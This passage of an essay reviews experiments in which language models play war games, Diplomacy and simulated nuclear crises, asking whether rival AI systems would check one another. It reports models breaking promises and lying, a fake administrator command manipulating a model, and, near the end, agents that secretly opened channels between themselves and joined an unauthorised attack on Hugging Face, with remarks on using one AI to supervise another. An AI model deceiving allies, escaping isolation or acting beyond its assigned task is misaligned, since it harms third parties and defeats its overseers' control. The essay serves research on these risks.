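A third player adds another chance of an attack even if nobody becomes more aggressive. If players decide independently, a war rate of 65 per cent between two players means that each attacks with a probability of about 41 per cent, since the chance that neither attacks is 0.59 × 0.59, or 35 per cent. A third player who is equally likely to attack reduces the chance of peace to about 21 per cent, which raises the war rate to 79 per cent. Under this assumption, the extra player alone would account for about 14 of the 16 percentage points by which war increased.

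However, this calculation treats four different models as one average player. Sonnet never attacked a copy of itself in the basic game, so the calculation predicts no wars when a third copy joins, but six of its 20 three-player games ended in war. When the calculation is done for each model separately, the predicted rate is about 71 per cent, which explains about 6 of the 16 points. Most of the remaining 10 come from Sonnet's six wars, which is a small number of games to rely on.

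Chupilkin's counts of attackers also suggest that behaviour changed. In the two-player games, 79 of 160 players attacked (49 per cent), compared with 149 of 240 (62 per cent) in the three-player games. All three players attacked in 33 games, whereas independent decisions at the two-player rates would have produced about 18 such games. The players could not communicate to coordinate, so copies of one model probably reacted alike to the same instructions. Chupilkin attributes the higher attack rate to the fact that a player who holds back has to trust two others instead of one. In the three-player games, the models' written reasons more often mentioned the danger of being attacked first.

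The experiment is therefore some evidence that more players make war more likely, but it can't test whether rivals check one another. An attack has no particular target, all players are equally strong, and nobody can form an alliance, so when two of three players attack in the same period, they haven't joined forces against the third. The game also leaves out Waltz's reasons for preferring two great powers, such as their not having to depend on allies. The payoffs are harsher than in a true security dilemma, because a player does best by attacking a peaceful rival and so has a motive for war even with nothing to fear.

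### Alliances on a board

The board game Diplomacy comes much closer to a balance of power. According to the rules in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), seven players each run a European great power, negotiate in private and then submit their orders at the same time. A player who captures 18 of the 34 supply centres wins outright. If nobody does, the survivors may share a draw. No rule forces players to keep their promises, so the weaker ones can stop a leader only by joining forces and trusting each other to some extent.

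Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, wrote software that lets ordinary language models play Diplomacy without special training. In their main test, about a dozen models each played France in 20 games, with six copies of Devstral-Small, a much smaller model, playing the other powers. Larger models generally did better. OpenAI's o3 came first, with Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, close behind.

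Duffy and colleagues offer only indirect evidence on balancing, because they did not measure how often the weaker powers allied against the leader. Each player rated every other on a scale from ally to enemy, and these relations usually soured as a power grew. In one place Duffy and colleagues say the other powers become less friendly to the growing power, which would resemble balancing, but in another they say the growing power comes to see all the others as enemies, which would not.

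o3 stayed on good terms with its neighbours even after it had built up a large military. If stronger models can do this reliably, they may be able to grow without provoking a coalition. But o3's friendships may also have had a cost. It did clearly better than Kimi-K2 when Duffy and colleagues removed negotiation from the game, but not when the players could talk. They suspected that o3 had been reluctant to take territory from its allies.

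A smaller experiment is more discouraging for the idea that rivals prevent domination. With ordinary instructions, Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France. When the instructions pressed it to attack and told it that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards", it won 9 of 10 against six rivals. The rivals seem to have been small models too, and small models often gave illegal orders, so they may have been willing to balance against France but not skilled enough to do it.

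A coalition against a leader also depends on its members keeping their promises to attack together and support each other. Duffy and colleagues tested four models in eight games each and used another language model to compare promises with the orders that followed. On average, the four models broke between 35 and 51 per cent of their promises. They were fairly reliable when they promised to stay neutral, but broke 60 to 78 per cent of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units. Some of these failures may have been mistakes, because models often got support orders wrong.

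In another test, six powers began by regarding the seventh as an enemy, and the seventh tried various ways of winning them over. Duffy and colleagues report that lies succeeded in 11 per cent of attempts, and a fake command from an administrator in 31 per cent. Qin's bribes and rumours worked on the kings and officials who opposed it, and AI coalitions might also be vulnerable to fake commands. However, the test targeted only one model, Mistral-Small, and stronger models may be harder to fool.

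According to *SPIN-Bench* (2025), which also used Diplomacy, OpenAI's o1 played worse when it could negotiate, and models seldom changed their strategy after a betrayal or a new alliance. A player that doesn't adjust to such events can't balance well, since the most dangerous rival may change several times in one game.

*Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a version of Diplomacy set in China's Warring States period. Seven copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each control one state on a map of 46 territories, with instructions based partly on Sima Qian's history and the writings of Han Feizi. The game allows coalitions against Qin, but it is a poor check on the history. The model's training data probably includes Qin's victory, and the model may treat Qin as a threat for that reason alone.

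Models can reason about alliances. In one game of *Agent Island* (2026), in which players vote to eliminate each other, a model noticed that three rivals had voted together against its oldest ally. It argued for voting out the player who connected the three, to break up the bloc. This is balancing against a threat, but it is one player's reasoning in one game. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) asks models directly whether a state should balance, bandwagon, pass the buck or maximise its power. Their answers are useful to anyone who might take a model's advice, but a model that advises a government to balance might not do so when it is a contender itself.

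### Simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested how models behave under much greater pressure in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He put GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in charge of two nuclear superpowers loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals. They played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one between each model and a copy of itself. Every turn, each leader announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could be anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war and did not have to match the announcement.

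In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side reduced its own violence only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing badly. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times, random accidents in the simulation escalated GPT-5.2's less extreme choices.

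The rules partly explain this. The side that chose the more violent action gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game, so a concession brought a player closer to defeat. Neither side could gain from a settlement. In some games, Payne also told the models that one state was rising and the other declining, and in all of those games they reasoned about acting before the balance shifted. This resembles the logic of preventive war, though Payne had also told the rising power in the scenario that the opportunity might not come again.

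Scoring affected the results even more clearly in *Age of LLM* (2026), a war game for two models. The models accepted only one of 14 peace proposals and three of 46 ceasefires. A win was worth three points and peace was worth one to each model, so a model gained by accepting peace only if its chance of winning was less than one in three. If one of them must win, they can't both have chances that low. War destroys value in Powell's model, but it created value in the game, and refusing peace was usually sensible.

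Deadlines had a large effect in Payne's games, as in Chupilkin's. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly because its opponents learned that it would hold back. It won six of its eight games with a deadline and used nuclear weapons in every one. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them. Still, Sonnet's behavior changed just as sharply in Chupilkin's game once it learned when play would end.

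Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games in Payne's experiment, whereas Sonnet was by far the most peaceful model in Chupilkin's. The experiments may have used different versions of Sonnet, but one game is weak evidence that a model is peaceful.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to be statistically confident about every finding. Each game had only two players, so nobody could join a coalition against the leader or side with it. His subjects for later work include alliances and crises with several parties.

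### Cooperation among agents from one developer

In July 2026, AI agents formed something like an alliance outside a game. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an internal evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, and some risked failing those tasks to get information for the group. The activity faded after many of the agents' runs had ended.

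Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI tools, which they said were often unreliable. The main figures are probably still good enough to show that the presence of many other capable agents did not prevent the attack.

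But these agents were not rivals. OpenAI ran all of them, they were copies of a small number of models, and they were all trying to get a passing score from an automated grader. One agent's success did not make another's less likely, so they had good reason to share what they learned. In a balance of power, these hundreds of copies might count as only one or two contenders.

Agents don't necessarily cooperate just because they are copies of one model, either. Copies of GPT-5 went to war in 95 per cent of Chupilkin's two-player games, and in Payne's simulation two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons against each other by the fourth turn. In both experiments the agents were told to compete, and the rules rewarded it. The shared goals of the agents in July seem to have mattered more than their shared origin. The incident therefore can't show how one company's agents would treat another's if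 their goals conflicted.

The agents found a way to communicate that nobody had arranged for them and organised large joint projects within days. This bears on whether people could keep AI systems apart. Anyone who hopes to use one AI to supervise another has to allow for such coordination, especially when both come from the same developer.

### What might change with stronger models

Chupilkin's experiment used GPT-5, and the Diplomacy tests used o3 and older models. By the time of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models will probably avoid some of the failures in these games. A stronger model should give fewer invalid orders, notice a dangerous leader sooner and be harder to deceive with a fake command, which would make balancing easier. But a stronger model in the lead might also be better at reassuring its neighbours, as o3 seems to have been.

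Models that play better are not necessarily more reliable allies. Duffy and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and how often it broke its promises. According to *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), stronger models can make things worse for the group when resources are scarce. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to have several strong models from different developers play against an equally strong leader and count how often they combined against it.

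Even that experiment would measure how models respond to a prompt as well as what they are inclined to do. A few sentences of encouragement tripled Devstral-Small's wins, and a stated deadline ended Sonnet's restraint. A future system that pursued its own goals over many years might treat rivals quite differently from a model given a role and a scoring rule for one game. Chupilkin presents such experiments as a way to examine theories and suggest hypotheses, not as evidence of how states would behave, and the same caution applies to predicting the behavior of much more capable AI.

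The games also provide almost no evidence about bystanders. Diplomacy has no civilians, and Chupilkin's players can lose only the game. Payne's crises come closest to showing how civilians would fare. GPT-5.2 tried to limit its nuclear strikes to military targets and avoid cities, while Gemini threatened to destroy its opponent's population centres. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from OpenAI's training, though nobody outside the company can confirm this. If he is right, civilians' safety in such a war would depend on how each developer had trained its system, and the rivalry itself would not protect them.
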